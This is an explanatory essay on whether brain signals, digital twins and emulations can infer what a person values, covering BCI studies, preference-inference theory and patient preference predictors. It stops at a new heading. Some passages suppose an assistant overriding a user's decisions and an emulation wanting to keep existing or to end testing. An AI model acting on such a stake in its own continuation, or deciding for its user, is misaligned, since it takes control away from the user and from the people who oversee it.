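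Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, recruited 25 people aged 19 to 27 to watch or control software agents in three tasks: a robotic arm that moved a block, a lunar lander, and the game Flappy Bird. When participants only watched, the researchers made the agent perform badly some of the time. In the arm task, it might move smoothly to the wrong place or jerk about and drop the block. The decoder was meant to estimate from blood flow how well the agent was doing.

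The results depended heavily on whose data the decoder was trained on. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both false alarms and misses. The middle column gives scores for classifying performance as good or bad, and the last column for classifying it as good, mediocre or terrible.

| Training data | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|
| The tested person only | 0.79 | 0.75 |
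| A group including the tested person | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Other people only | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Other people, plus a fifth of the tested person's data | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Guessing | 0.50 | 0.33 |

A decoder trained on other people was no better than guessing, and adding a little personal data helped only slightly. The scores in the first two rows may also be too high. The decoder used stretches of five to seven seconds that began only one or two seconds apart, so neighbouring stretches shared most of their data. If some neighbours were in the training data and others in the test data, the decoder could have done well by recognising the moment a stretch came from. *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues, 2025), the group's earlier analysis, reported about 77 percent for two levels and 72 percent for three, so the choice of analysis seems to matter a good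 deal.

In July 2026 the group used the signal to train a robot. Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026), in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, used recordings from 21 people who had watched or steered the simulated arm. They fed the decoder's output into the learning process in three places. Using it to change the reward made little or no difference, using it to change how often the robot revisited an experience helped modestly, and using it to change the robot's estimate of how good an action was in a given situation produced the largest gain. The signal helped most at the very start of training, and made no difference once the robot already succeeded in more than about a fifth of its attempts.

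When the researchers added artificial noise to the decoder's output, the gains shrank, which is good evidence that the decoded signal had caused them. But the decoder had learned from labels that software generated by comparing the agent's actions with those of near-optimal programs. A robot could have learned directly from those labels, without brain data. Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may not match what participants thought of the robot.

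None of these experiments compared brain signals with ordinary ratings, such as a thumbs-down button, so it's unclear whether the signals are any better. Researchers often justify using brain signals by pointing out that giving ratings is tiring and that some people can't move or speak. That's a fair argument for a robot that needs thousands of judgements, but a weaker one for a speech BCI like Harrell's, since he already rates his sentences.

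### Who says the signal means "approval"?

Researchers can identify a brain signal as approval only by matching it to a report, a choice or some other sign of what the person thinks. This need for an outside label is called the grounding problem. The mood decoder's labels came from questionnaires, the error decoder's from experimenters who had decided which robot actions were wrong, and the fNIRS decoder's from computer programs that were good at the task.

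A decoder can reproduce the errors in the data it was trained to match. Suppose a user approves of 60 out of 100 drafted replies but marks 80 as good, because rejecting a draft means several minutes of extra work. A perfect decoder trained on his ratings would also report 80 approvals, including 20 for drafts he disliked. Better electrodes wouldn't help, because the decoder would already match his ratings exactly. More data would tend to average out random slips in his ratings, but not his habit of approving drafts he dislikes.

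His brain activity might still differ between drafts he likes and drafts he only tolerates, and software could perhaps find two patterns among the drafts he rated as good. But to learn which pattern reflected real approval, the researchers would have to show him examples of each and ask him, so they would again be relying on his own report.

Brain signals can't replace a user's own reports altogether, but they could help when there is no time to ask. A user could rate a few hundred replies in advance, when nobody is waiting and they feel free to reject any of them. A decoder trained to predict those ratings from brain activity could then estimate the user's opinion of new replies during a conversation.

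### Is there a value in the brain to find?

Many neuroscientists who study choice assume that the brain keeps something like a score for everything a person might choose. On their account, it converts apples, money, effort and delay into a common currency and picks the option with the highest value. Such a score would make grounding easier, because a BCI that found it could read what its user valued directly.

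Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that the brain doesn't normally store a score for how much each option is worth. The region researchers most often credit with storing such scores is the orbitofrontal cortex, behind the forehead and above the eyes. Hayden and Niv accept that activity there correlates with what people and animals prefer. But attention, planned actions and the vigour of a response also correlate with preference, so the neurons may be signalling one of those.

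They also point out that people can choose without any overall score. Suppose someone picks the cheaper of two meals if their prices differ by more than $2, and otherwise picks the tastier one. Meal A costs $10 and is the tastiest, B costs $8.50 and is the second tastiest, and C costs $7 and is the least tasty. He picks A over B and B over C, because each pair differs by only $1.50. But he picks C over A, because C is $3 cheaper. No set of scores can produce these choices, since A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

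Hayden and Niv also argue that different ways of asking people what something is worth give different answers. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic proposed that this happens because people construct preferences when asked for them. If so, a BCI might detect no opinion of a dinner that the user had not yet considered. Hayden and Niv suggest that people and animals often learn directly what to do in a situation, without working out what each option is worth.

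The strongest evidence on the other side comes from experiments that changed brain activity instead of only recording it. *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* (2020) reports that a weak current in monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex raised the value of individual offers and shifted the animals' choices in a predictable direction. A stronger current made their choices more erratic. Changing a signal that merely accompanied the choice shouldn't have these effects. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, describe separate groups of neurons for the value of each juice on offer, the chosen juice and the chosen juice's value.

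Padoa-Schioppa told WashU Medicine that the same circuit probably handles choices between investments, election candidates and even spouses. That goes far beyond the evidence, which comes from monkeys choosing between drinks. Even for simple choices, the region involved, the orbitofrontal cortex, may not be essential. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, note that animals can make such choices without it when they have already experienced the rewards directly, and favour the view that it represents how a task is structured.

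The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Hayden and Niv accept that the brain can calculate values when it needs to. The stimulation experiments make it likely that monkeys do this when they compare juices, but that doesn't imply that a man's brain holds a score for keeping Friday free for his daughter.

### What a person wants, and how badly he pursues it

Even a complete record of a user's behaviour wouldn't be enough to infer his values. People act against their own interests, so engineers would have to separate what he wants from the mistakes he makes in pursuing it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this can't be done from behaviour alone.

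They describe a person with two parts. The reward function, R, assigns a number to each action in each situation according to how much he wants it. The planner, p, turns those wants into behaviour and includes all his biases and bad habits. His behaviour, π, is what the planner produces from the reward function:

π = p(R)

An observer sees only π. Now define an opposite planner, −p, that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Give this opposite planner the opposite wants, and the two minus signs cancel:

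(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

Take a user who phones his sister every Sunday when he could watch a film. At least three accounts fit:

| Value of phoning | Value of the film | How he chooses | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Picks what he wants most | Phones |
| −1 | 0 | Picks what he wants least | Phones |
| 0 | 0 | Always phones on Sundays | Phones |

An assistant that relied on the first account would help him place the call. If it relied on the second, it would try to stop him, and if it relied on the third, it would have no reason to do either.

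Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the second account, even though it sounds absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could describe each account. Reversing both parts of the original account adds only a couple of minus signs, so the result is almost exactly as simple. The pure habit account is about as simple or simpler. They argue, less formally, that the true account is probably longer because it has to include the details of human bias. For example, irrelevant numbers can sway what people will pay for things, and seem to do so more for chocolate than for wine.

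Watching the user for longer wouldn't help, since the proof already assumes that the observer knows what he would do in every possible situation. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* makes the related point that if two theories always predict the same thing, no data will change how likely one is relative to the other. This uncertainty matters a great deal if an engineer's software acts on what the user supposedly wants, but it is harmless if the engineer only wants to predict what he will do.

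The proof is limited because its measure of simplicity depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the true account was the shortest, but only if they already knew the true account.

In this framework, what a person says he wants is one more kind of behaviour, so it can't settle what his values are. The reversed planner also makes him say the opposite of what he wants. To take his word, the engineers have to assume that he usually tells the truth about his wants. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, and they think people rely on such assumptions whenever they judge one another's motives. They hope that a few modest ones will be enough.

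#### What brain data adds

The theorem is about behaviour, so a brain recording is extra evidence that could help with the third account in the table. If the user's brain showed no sign of comparing the call with the film, habit would become a more likely explanation. If stimulating a region changed how often he phoned, that would help show which brain activity led to the choice.

A brain recording is less useful for telling whether a user wants something or dreads it. Suppose some neurons fire strongly whenever he thinks about phoning his sister. They might signal that he wants to call her, or that he dreads it and is drawn to what he dreads. Engineers could check whether the same neurons fire when he is thirsty and sees a glass of water. This test assumes that thirsty people want water, which is a good starting point because nobody would dispute it.

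Harder cases need assumptions that people do dispute. For example, a man might plan every evening to do his physiotherapy exercises and put them off every morning. Recordings might show a strong expected-reward signal for the exercises in the evening and a weak one in the morning. This would explain his behaviour quite well, but engineers couldn't tell from it whether he wants to exercise but struggles to do it in the morning, or dislikes exercise and makes rash plans in the evening.

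It is reasonable to assume that what a user says repeatedly, when calm, well informed and under no pressure, counts for more than what they do on a tired morning. The user might disagree, so they should decide how much weight each gets.

### Desires a person disowns

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* offers a way to describe the man's conflict. A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, such as staying in bed. A second-order desire is about one's own desires, such as wishing one didn't want to stay in bed. Frankfurt was most interested in cases where a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves him to act.

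Frankfurt's best-known example compares two drug addicts who both crave the drug and take it. The willing addict is happy to have the craving, while the unwilling addict hates it and wants to act on his desire to stop instead. Frankfurt says that when the unwilling addict takes the drug, he is moved by a force that he doesn't regard as his own.

A decoder of expected reward could detect the same strong signal in both men. An assistant that treated that signal as a measure of what its user valued would serve the unwilling addict's craving against his wishes, and it might give the man who had resolved to quit smoking his cigarettes before he asked for them. Even a very accurate measurement of a desire's strength may reveal nothing about the person's attitude towards that desire.

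Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is only another desire, so it isn't obvious why it should count as what the whole person wants. A man raised to be ashamed of wanting rest may wish he didn't want it, and he might be better off without that wish. This is a good reason not to build an assistant that always follows the higher-order desire. It also makes endorsement harder to decode, because even a reliable signal for "I wish I didn't want this" wouldn't show whether he would keep that wish after thinking about where it came from.

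None of the experiments on reward, mood or errors tested for endorsement of this kind. To test for it, researchers could record a user's brain activity while he makes a decision, take a quick rating straight afterwards, and ask him a week later whether he stands by the decision. If the recording and the rating together predicted his later answer better than the rating alone, the recording would contain some information about endorsement. His later answer might be wrong too, since people find excuses for what they have already done. Collecting the data would also be slow, since 300 answers would take five months at two decisions worth asking about per day.

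## Can a machine build a working model of one person's mind?

A user would need months to give three hundred answers about what he endorses, and that would still be very little data for training a model. A model that already captured what people have in common would need fewer answers from each new user. Researchers are working on three kinds of personal model, which differ a lot in what they try to predict or copy.

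A brain-signal model predicts a person's brain activity. A digital twin predicts what the person would say or choose, usually from interviews and surveys rather than brain data. An emulation would reproduce the brain processes that produce the choice. Suppose a man keeps Friday evenings free for his daughter, and a friend phones to invite him to dinner on Friday. A brain-signal model might predict how his auditory cortex responds to the friend's voice. A digital twin would predict that he declines. An emulation would go through the same steps that lead him to decline.

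### Filling in hidden brain activity

Brain foundation models learn from many people's recordings, most of which have no labels. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) explains that such a model learns the regularities of brain activity without labels marking, for example, which recordings show a seizure.

The usual method is masking, in which software hides part of a recording and trains the model to fill it in. Chen, Wang and Yue (2026), in *iBrain*, cut each second of each channel into ten pieces, blanked out half of the pieces, and had the model predict them from the rest. For voltages, the training reduces this error:

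error = average of (predicted voltage − actual voltage)² over the hidden pieces

The model can use one electrode's signal to fill a gap in a neighbour's only after it has learned that the two usually rise and fall together. iBrain was trained on about 26 million one-second recordings from humans and animals, or just over 7,000 hours.

Engineers then attach a small output layer and train the model on labeled recordings from the new task. In one test with a monkey's reaching movements, iBrain accounted for 91 percent of the variation in movement when trained on all the labeled trials and 82 percent when trained on a tenth of them. In another test, the same cut in labels lowered the figure from 90 to 59 percent, so pretraining doesn't always make up for missing labels.

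Increasing pretraining from 500 to 7,160 hours raised the result on the reaching test only from 88 to 91 percent. Chen and colleagues suspect that long recordings from the same brain are mostly repetitive, and that a wider range of people and tasks would help more.

### How much one person has to contribute

Suppose an implant records two neurons. One fires when the user intends to move left, and the other when the user intends to move right. A model trained on thousands of hours of other people's data could learn that such neurons exist, but not which of these two is which. *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder* (Ye, Rizzoglio and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to explain why other people's data can never fully replace the user's own.

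A decoder pretrained on about 2,000 hours of recordings from more than 30 monkeys and humans beat decoders trained from scratch when there was less than about an hour and a half of data for the new task, and roughly matched them when there was more. A separate comparison started with an hour and a half of data for the test task, nearly all from one monkey. Adding 200 hours from that same monkey improved performance slightly, but adding 200 hours from other monkeys did not.

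Pretraining is most useful when the new person has contributed little data. Oganesian, Hashemi and Shanechi (2025) tested this in *BaRISTA* with ten epilepsy patients who watched Hollywood films with electrodes in their brains. They scored how well a model could detect the start of a sentence in the film, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.683 without pretraining and 0.841 with pretraining on the other patients. Including the test patient's own recordings in the pretraining raised the score only to 0.862. In all three cases, the model still had to learn the task from some of that patient's labeled data.

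Pretraining can greatly reduce the number of labeled trials a decoder needs. Tang, Spalding and Cogan (2026), in *Pretraining for Sample-Efficient Neural Interfaces*, tested how well decoding transfers from one person to another. Their pretrained model needed about 164 labeled trials to reach the accuracy that otherwise took 3,500. For speech, *A cross-species neural foundation model for end-to-end speech decoding* (2025) reports a word error rate of 10.22 percent, down from 24.69 percent for the previous system of its type. The newer system also has a new language model, so pretraining on several species can't account for all of the improvement.

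### What is personal about a personal model?

A model can predict a person's brain activity quite well while capturing almost nothing specific to that person. TRIBE v2, a model from Meta, predicts the fMRI response to video, sound and text, the reverse of what a decoder does. In *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026) used more than 1,000 hours of scans from 720 people. For people not in its training data, TRIBE v2 predicted the group's average response better than most individuals' own scans did. This is a good result for neuroscience, but it makes TRIBE v2 a model of the average person.

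D'Ascoli and colleagues adapted the model to each person using at most an hour of that person's data. The adapted model's predictions were two to four times as good as those of a simple linear model trained on that person's data alone.

Moussa and Toneva (2026), in *RABBiT*, separate the personal part explicitly. Their model predicts how a brain region responds to speech as a sum:

predicted response = shared part + personal part

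The shared part of each region combines 100 patterns of activity that the model learned across people. The personal part has only 15, so fitting it to a new listener takes as little as ten minutes of fMRI. The early hearing areas respond much the same way in everyone, and the personal part helped most in the higher language areas, where people differ more.

The personal part may also describe the recording day as much as the person. Tao and Chen (2026), in *Do Personal Adapters Carry Over Across Sessions?*, tested this with three EEG foundation models that distinguish imagined left-hand from right-hand movements. They left each model unchanged and fitted a small set of extra numbers, called an adapter, to each user. Across 235 people, the adapters raised accuracy by 1.5 to 5.4 percentage points on average within a single session.

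They then took 54 people with recordings from two days and tested each person's first-day adapter, along with other people's adapters, on the second day's recordings. The table gives the percentage of second-day trials that each model got right.

| Model | No adapter | Someone else's, day 1 | Own, day 1 | Own, day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBraMod | 70.01 | 67.13 | 70.05 | 71.65 |
| REVE | 77.99 | 76.68 | 79.30 | 80.13 |
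| LaBraM | 76.39 | 75.28 | 78.03 | 78.36 |

The old adapter kept 83 percent of the gain from a fresh one for LaBraM, 61 percent for REVE, and almost none for CBraMod. Even so, CBraMod's users did better with their own old adapter than with someone else's. If Tao and Chen had made only that comparison, they would have mistaken the harm from a stranger's adapter for a benefit from the user's own adapter.

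Updating an old adapter with 5 to 20 new labels mostly didn't help, and it made LaBraM perform worse. Most EEG foundation models don't update once they are in use (*NeuroOnline*, 2026), so a user whose signals change would have to recalibrate.

### What Synchron and Shanechi are building

In March 2025 Synchron (2025) announced Chiral, which it calls a foundation model of human cognition. Synchron planned to work with the chip company NVIDIA, first speeding up the decoding of movement signals, then adding information about the user's surroundings with the help of simulated homes, and finally training Chiral on users' brain data with their identities removed. An undated investment announcement from NRFC, an Australian government fund, includes Synchron's statement that its implant is "now powered by Chiral AI".

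The word "cognition" overstates what the implant can record, because the electrodes sit mainly beside the brain area that controls the feet. Synchron cited 20 patient-years of experience, but that figure counts only how long people had carried the implants. The announcement gives no accuracy figures for Chiral. In a *Nature* article that Scientific American republished, Synchron's Tom Oxley said that the company's models are finding signals in what had looked like noise. He expects that combining brain data with other digital data will increasingly support inferences about people's inner lives.

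Shanechi is more cautious, although foundation models are central to her work on psychiatric illness. "It's not magic," she said, explaining that a model can decode only what its training data allow and that such data are hard to get. She doesn't yet know whether symptoms will show up across many brain regions or only in specific ones.

Some personal facts seem to be recoverable from brain recordings. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025), in *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions*, describe BrainLM, a model trained on 6,700 hours of fMRI that can predict a person's age and anxiety. An anxiety score is still far from a model of what someone is anxious about. Bhattacharjee et al. also stress that current models can't read arbitrary thoughts without the person's cooperation and a good deal of training.

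### Digital twins made of words

People's own words are a much easier source for that. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford University had an AI interview 1,052 Americans about their lives for two hours each. To simulate a participant, software gave a language model the transcript and asked it to answer as that person would. The simulations and the participants both answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire. The participants took it twice, two weeks apart, because people don't always give the same answers.

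The simulations matched 68.85 percent of participants' answers, which is 85 percent of the rate at which participants matched their own answers when asked the same questions again (81.25 percent). *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) gives 86 percent for a version that combines interviews with surveys.

Simulations given only a participant's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 71 percent on the same scale, so two hours of conversation added 14 points. The 85 percent score therefore doesn't mean that the model captured 85 percent of what there was to know about each person.

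Later twins have done about as well. One widely used dataset covers 2,058 Americans who answered questions in four rounds. In the last round they repeated 17 experiments, mostly classic tests of biased judgment, according to *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026). Twins built from their answers were right 71.7 percent of the time, which is 87.7 percent of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers. But the twins reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects the researchers looked for.

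A twin can also be accurate while capturing little about the person it models. If 80 of 100 people would accept a medical test, a model that predicts "accept" for everyone is 80 percent accurate but doesn't distinguish between any of them. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* therefore also measures whether twins differ from one another in the way their people do, and whether their errors depend on how extreme the person's answer is. If twins' predictions were too close to the middle, they would be too high for people with low answers and too low for people with high ones.

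A team at Columbia University, including Tianyi Peng and Olivier Toubia, ran 19 new studies in 2025 and compared people with their digital twins on 164 outcomes. The correlation averaged only about 0.2, which means the twins' answers typically accounted for roughly 4 percent of the variation in people's answers. Personal details helped the twins rank people relative to one another but did little to improve their predictions of a particular person's exact answer.

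Tao and Chen's swap would be a useful test here too. Researchers could have each twin answer for a stranger of the same age, gender and politics. If accuracy barely fell, the twin would mostly be a model of people who share those traits. Such a twin could still be a reasonable prior for a BCI that suggests replies, as long as the user can easily reject them.

### Predicting what a patient would want

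The stakes are higher when the person can't reject anything. If a patient is unconscious, doctors usually ask a relative what the patient would have chosen. A 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues found that these surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly about 68 percent of the time, mostly in hypothetical scenarios. Many surrogates also find the responsibility very distressing.

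In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, which would estimate a patient's wishes from those of people with similar characteristics. Critics objected that this treats the patient as a statistic. Even if most 80-year-old women in a patient's situation refused a ventilator, that wouldn't be her reason for refusing one.

Brian Earp and colleagues responded in 2024 with the personalised patient preference predictor, or P4. They would fine-tune a language model on material such as the patient's emails, social media posts and earlier treatment decisions, then ask it about a proposed treatment. They argue that its predictions would reflect her values and reasons more directly than predictions from population data.

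That is an improvement, but her emails may not contain the relevant reasons. Most people rarely write about ventilators, and someone who jokes to friends that they should "just pull the plug" may not mean it. Where the record is thin, the model would have to rely on what it had learned from other people, and her family might not be able to tell this from its fluent answer. Developers could at least compare its prediction with one from the same model without her data. If the two were the same, her family should know that her data had not changed the prediction.

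Some patients would also rather have their family decide, even if the family is more likely to guess wrong. A P4 could predict that preference too, but it would be simpler to ask people while they are well. They could also say then whether they want a P4 built for them.

A full P4 doesn't seem to have reached patients. In 2025 Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad at the University of Washington was developing an AI surrogate intended for a trauma hospital in Seattle, but it was still at the research stage. A P4 would also be hard to test convincingly. Researchers can ask healthy people what they would want if they were unconscious and check whether the model predicts their answers, but they can't do the same with patients who are already unconscious.

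### How far emulation has come

An emulation might avoid the problem of missing emails, because it would copy the brain that has the preferences, but it is much further away. In 1986 scientists published a nearly complete wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons. A map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, followed in 2024, and Philip Shiu and colleagues used it for a simulation that correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding. In 2025 a large American project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex.

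A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as the fly's. Researchers make these wiring diagrams from thin slices of dead tissue. The diagrams also leave out much of what an emulation would need, including how strong each connection is and how learning changes it, and an implant with 256 electrodes can't supply that information.

*Perturbational Validity for Foundation Models of Brain Dynamics* (2026) proposes a less ambitious way to get at the processes, which is to judge a model by whether it can predict how a new person's brain will respond to an intervention. Suppose activity in one brain region always rises when a patient's mood improves. One model treats the activity as a cause of the better mood, and another treats it as a result. The two make the same predictions until a doctor stimulates the region, and then only one can be right. This matters for closed-loop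 stimulation, where a model that predicts well only in the absence of intervention could recommend a useless treatment.

### The right answer for the wrong reason

Digital twins have a similar problem with choices. The man's twin may correctly predict that he will decline dinner on Fridays without representing anything about his daughter. If she moves abroad, he will probably start accepting, but a twin that learned only "no on Fridays" will keep predicting that he will decline.

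Functionalists define a mental state by what causes it and what it causes. On that view, a twin would represent a person's reasons if its internal states responded to every change in the person's circumstances as those reasons do. The philosopher Ned Block objected in 1981 to any test based only on behaviour. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation and just looks up the right one. It would answer as an intelligent person does, but it wouldn't be thinking. Many functionalists agree with him about that machine, because its inner workings are nothing like a person's.

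No real twin comes close to answering correctly in every situation, so engineers can settle for a more modest test. They could delete the passage in which the man talks about his daughter, or add that she has moved abroad, and see whether the prediction for Friday changes. The twin's own explanation of its answer is weaker evidence, because a language model can produce a plausible reason that had no effect on the answer.

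The distinction matters most in unfamiliar situations. *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* (niplav, 2021) places brain emulations and imitations of humans on one spectrum, and argues that an imitation is much less trustworthy than an emulation in situations unlike those it learned from. A P4 would face this problem because most patients have never been in the situation it has to judge.

### When the model and the person disagree

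Suppose the man accepts a Friday invitation and his assistant, relying on the twin, tells him that this isn't like him. His answer should still settle what he wants to do. The philosopher Richard Moran argues that people normally know what they intend by making up their minds, not by collecting evidence about themselves. By accepting, the man has made a decision, not a bad forecast of his own behaviour.

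The twin may well be better than he is at predicting what he will do. Someone who has promised for ten weeks to exercise in the morning and never done so is a poor judge of whether he will in week eleven. An assistant could reasonably point this out and offer an evening session, but it shouldn't cancel the morning one, because predicting someone's behaviour correctly doesn't give it the right to decide for them.

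Such disagreements are common even with a good model because people are inconsistent. In the dataset of 2,058 Americans, participants repeated about 82 percent of their answers when asked again. A twin that perfectly reproduced the first set of answers would contradict the second on nearly one question in five. Some of those contradictions would be careless answers and some would be real changes of mind, and telling them apart would require asking the person.

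When a patient is unconscious, there is no current decision to defer to. If she wrote a clear instruction for this situation, it should normally outweigh a model's prediction, because she wrote it to decide the matter. A model is more useful when she left no instruction, or one that doesn't fit what has happened.

### People who are torn, and people who change

Some people don't have one stable answer for a model to find. Suppose a woman is torn about moving into a care home. On a scale of 1 to 5, she rates the idea 1 on half the days and 5 on the others. If engineers score a model of her by average squared error, one that always answers 3 will score better than one that answers 1 or 5 at random, even though she never answers 3. Always answering 3 gives an error of 4, while answering at random gives an error of 0 half the time and 16 the other half, which averages 8.

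A better twin would assign a probability of one half to each of two strong, opposite answers and leave the choice to her. It should also record the date of everything it learns. If her answers were mostly 1 last year and are mostly 5 now, she may have changed her mind, and an average over both years would not match her view in either.

Giving recent data more weight helps a model keep up with changes in a person's outlook, but it can also make a bad month look like a lasting change. Some changes happen only after the event the model is meant to evaluate. In 2011 Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues published a survey of people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed. Of the 65 whose answers they analysed, 47 said they were happy and 18 unhappy, though happier people may have been more likely to reply. Many of the 47 would probably have predicted something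 much bleaker before they were paralysed, and so would a P4 trained on their old emails.

The model could represent the patient as they were when they wrote the emails, which would respect their past decisions, or as they might be after adapting, which would give more weight to the life they would actually lead. More data wouldn't settle which to choose. If the patient can still communicate through a BCI, even slowly, the doctors should ask them.

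### Predictions that make themselves true

Acting on a prediction can also create the evidence for it. Suppose the man has accepted 4 of his last 10 invitations. His assistant estimates a 40 percent chance that he will accept the next one, and it automatically declines whenever the estimate is below 50 percent. After ten more invitations, he has accepted 4 out of 20, and the estimate has fallen to 20 percent. He might have wanted to go to four of the ten dinners the assistant declined, and his friends may have stopped inviting him by then.

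The assistant could avoid the arithmetical error by recording which refusals were its own and leaving them out of the training data, though that wouldn't bring back the friends. The assistant would also need to keep passing on some invitations it expects him to refuse, since only his answers can show that it is wrong.

A P4 can't make that correction. If it predicts that a patient would refuse life support and the doctors withdraw it, she dies, and nobody learns whether she would have been glad to survive. Developers therefore can't treat the absence of complaints in such cases as evidence that the predictions were right.

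A milder effect occurs when people see the model's predictions about them. A man who reads that he is "92 percent likely to prefer staying in" may take it as a fact about his character and stay in, or he may go out to prove the model wrong. To measure this effect, researchers could ask some users for their choice before showing them the prediction and others afterwards, then compare how often each group's choices match the prediction.

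### Could the model have experiences of its own?

Functionalists who think experience depends on what a system does would expect a complete emulation of a person to have experiences. David Chalmers supports this view with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace someone's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. The person's behaviour never changes. Chalmers finds it implausible that the person's experience would fade while they sincerely reported that nothing had changed.

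John Searle argued that simulating a process doesn't reproduce it. A simulated storm doesn't make anything wet, and he thought a simulated brain would likewise lack the causal powers that produce consciousness. Under Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness depends on the physical structure of the hardware, so a conventional computer would have almost none even if it ran a perfect emulation of a brain. Functionalists reply that a mind may be more like a calculation than a storm, since a simulated calculation does give the right answer.

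This disagreement matters little for the models that exist now. RABBiT predicts blood flow from speech, and even a functionalist has little reason to think it feels anything. The Stanford twins are a harder case only if the language model behind them is one too. All 1,052 twins used the same kind of model with different transcripts, so any experience would more plausibly belong to the language model than to 1,052 copies of the participants.

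A twin's own answers wouldn't help show whether it is conscious, because it is built to say what the person would say. If asked, an accurate twin would say it was conscious and wanted to go on existing, because the person would, whether or not the twin had any experiences.

The question would become urgent for a detailed emulation, because greater accuracy might bring greater moral risk. Doctors might want to run one to predict how badly a patient would suffer under a new treatment. If functionalists are right, the emulation could reliably predict that suffering only by suffering too. Its history would also diverge from the patient's as soon as it started running, and it might come to want things that the patient doesn't, such as an end to the test.

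## Is the interface part of the user?

A brain-computer interface in daily use may no longer be fully separate from the person using it. A woman with epilepsy said of her brain implant that "it became me". An emulation, by contrast, would be a separate being if it came to want things its original doesn't.

She may only have meant that the implant felt like part of her. A philosopher might argue that it really was part of her mind. A court might hold that removing it against her will was closer to injuring her than to taking back equipment. These claims need different kinds of evidence, and any of them can be true without the others. For example, a numb leg can feel like someone else's and still belong to its owner, and a cane can feel like part of a blind man's arm even though it doesn't think.

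### The implant that predicted seizures

The woman took part in an Australian trial of an implant that warned people when a seizure was likely. Surgeons placed electrodes on the surface of 15 people's brains, and software learned from each person's recordings which patterns tended to come before a seizure. Unlike an interface that carries out commands, the implant only gave advice. A hand-held unit showed the current risk so that the patient could take medication or get somewhere safe.

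For *Embodiment and Estrangement*, Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017) interviewed six of the 15. Four said the device had given them more confidence or control. One of the four was patient 6, the woman quoted above. She found the device "like an alien at first", later compared it to a teddy bear, and finally felt that she had found herself with it. She could bake and take a bath without worrying about a seizure. Patient 4 ignored the warnings and didn't regard the technology as an integral part of themselves.

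Patient 3 became depressed. She had coped with her epilepsy by pretending that it didn't exist, which was impossible with a unit that was "always beeping and always red". Before the operation she had felt strange only during seizures, but now she felt strange all the time. Gilbert and colleagues think that the warnings conflicted with her image of herself, and suggest that doctors may sometimes be right not to offer such implants to people who already struggle with how they see their illness. But patient 3 may also have received more warnings than patient 6. People can go about their day when a device often shows a low risk, and they would probably be less fond of one that was always red.

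Six interviews can't show how common either reaction is or whether the patients' new confidence was justified. Patient 6 said "nothing could stop me", which Gilbert and colleagues treat as a possible sign that she overestimated her abilities. Such overconfidence could be dangerous if the implant missed a seizure while she was in the bath.

*Consent in flux* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) discusses Patient R, a woman whose seizure-warning implant was removed against her wishes and who described this as the loss of "a part of me". Her account is very similar to patient 6's, and they may well be the same person, so they shouldn't count as independent cases.

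### Nine people who gave commands

Kögel, Jox and Friedrich (2020), in *What is it like to use a BCI?*, interviewed nine people with physical impairments, aged 24 to 77, who had tried BCIs that carry out commands. Eight of them had managed to operate one. Nicole, who controlled a robotic arm through implanted electrodes, recalled that on about the second day of training she stopped saying that she moved the robotic arm and started saying "I moved my arm". Neil also controlled a robotic arm through implanted electrodes, but to him it usually felt like using a tool. Mrs. Edlinger, who had ALS and had painted with an EEG system in more than 100 sessions, thought of the system as a friendly colleague and said that it hadn't changed who she was. Neither implanted electrodes nor long practice seems to guarantee that a device will feel like part of its user.

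Users generally felt that they were the ones acting, as long as the output matched what they had intended. But a match isn't always enough. Nancy Smith's piano played the notes she wanted and still seemed to play by itself.

When a command went wrong, users often blamed themselves. Walter got cross with himself for not concentrating properly. Wolfgang reasoned that the computer couldn't be making mistakes on purpose, so the fault had to be his. Self-blame can lead to more errors, because strong emotions interfere with the signal. Rudi said that a user had to be "dead inside", and Robert found that if he worried about one error, the next attempt failed too.

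Zhao and Lin interpret self-blame as a sign that the technology has become part of the user's agency, since people also blame themselves when their bodies fail them. The interviews don't fit this interpretation well. Walter and Wolfgang had each used an EEG cap for only three sessions. Nicole, who had done more than 100 sessions and felt the arm was hers, said the fault usually lay in the training or equipment because her brain "was doing what it was supposed to do". A beginner may blame his concentration because it is the only part of the system he can observe or change.

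### Measuring the feeling of control

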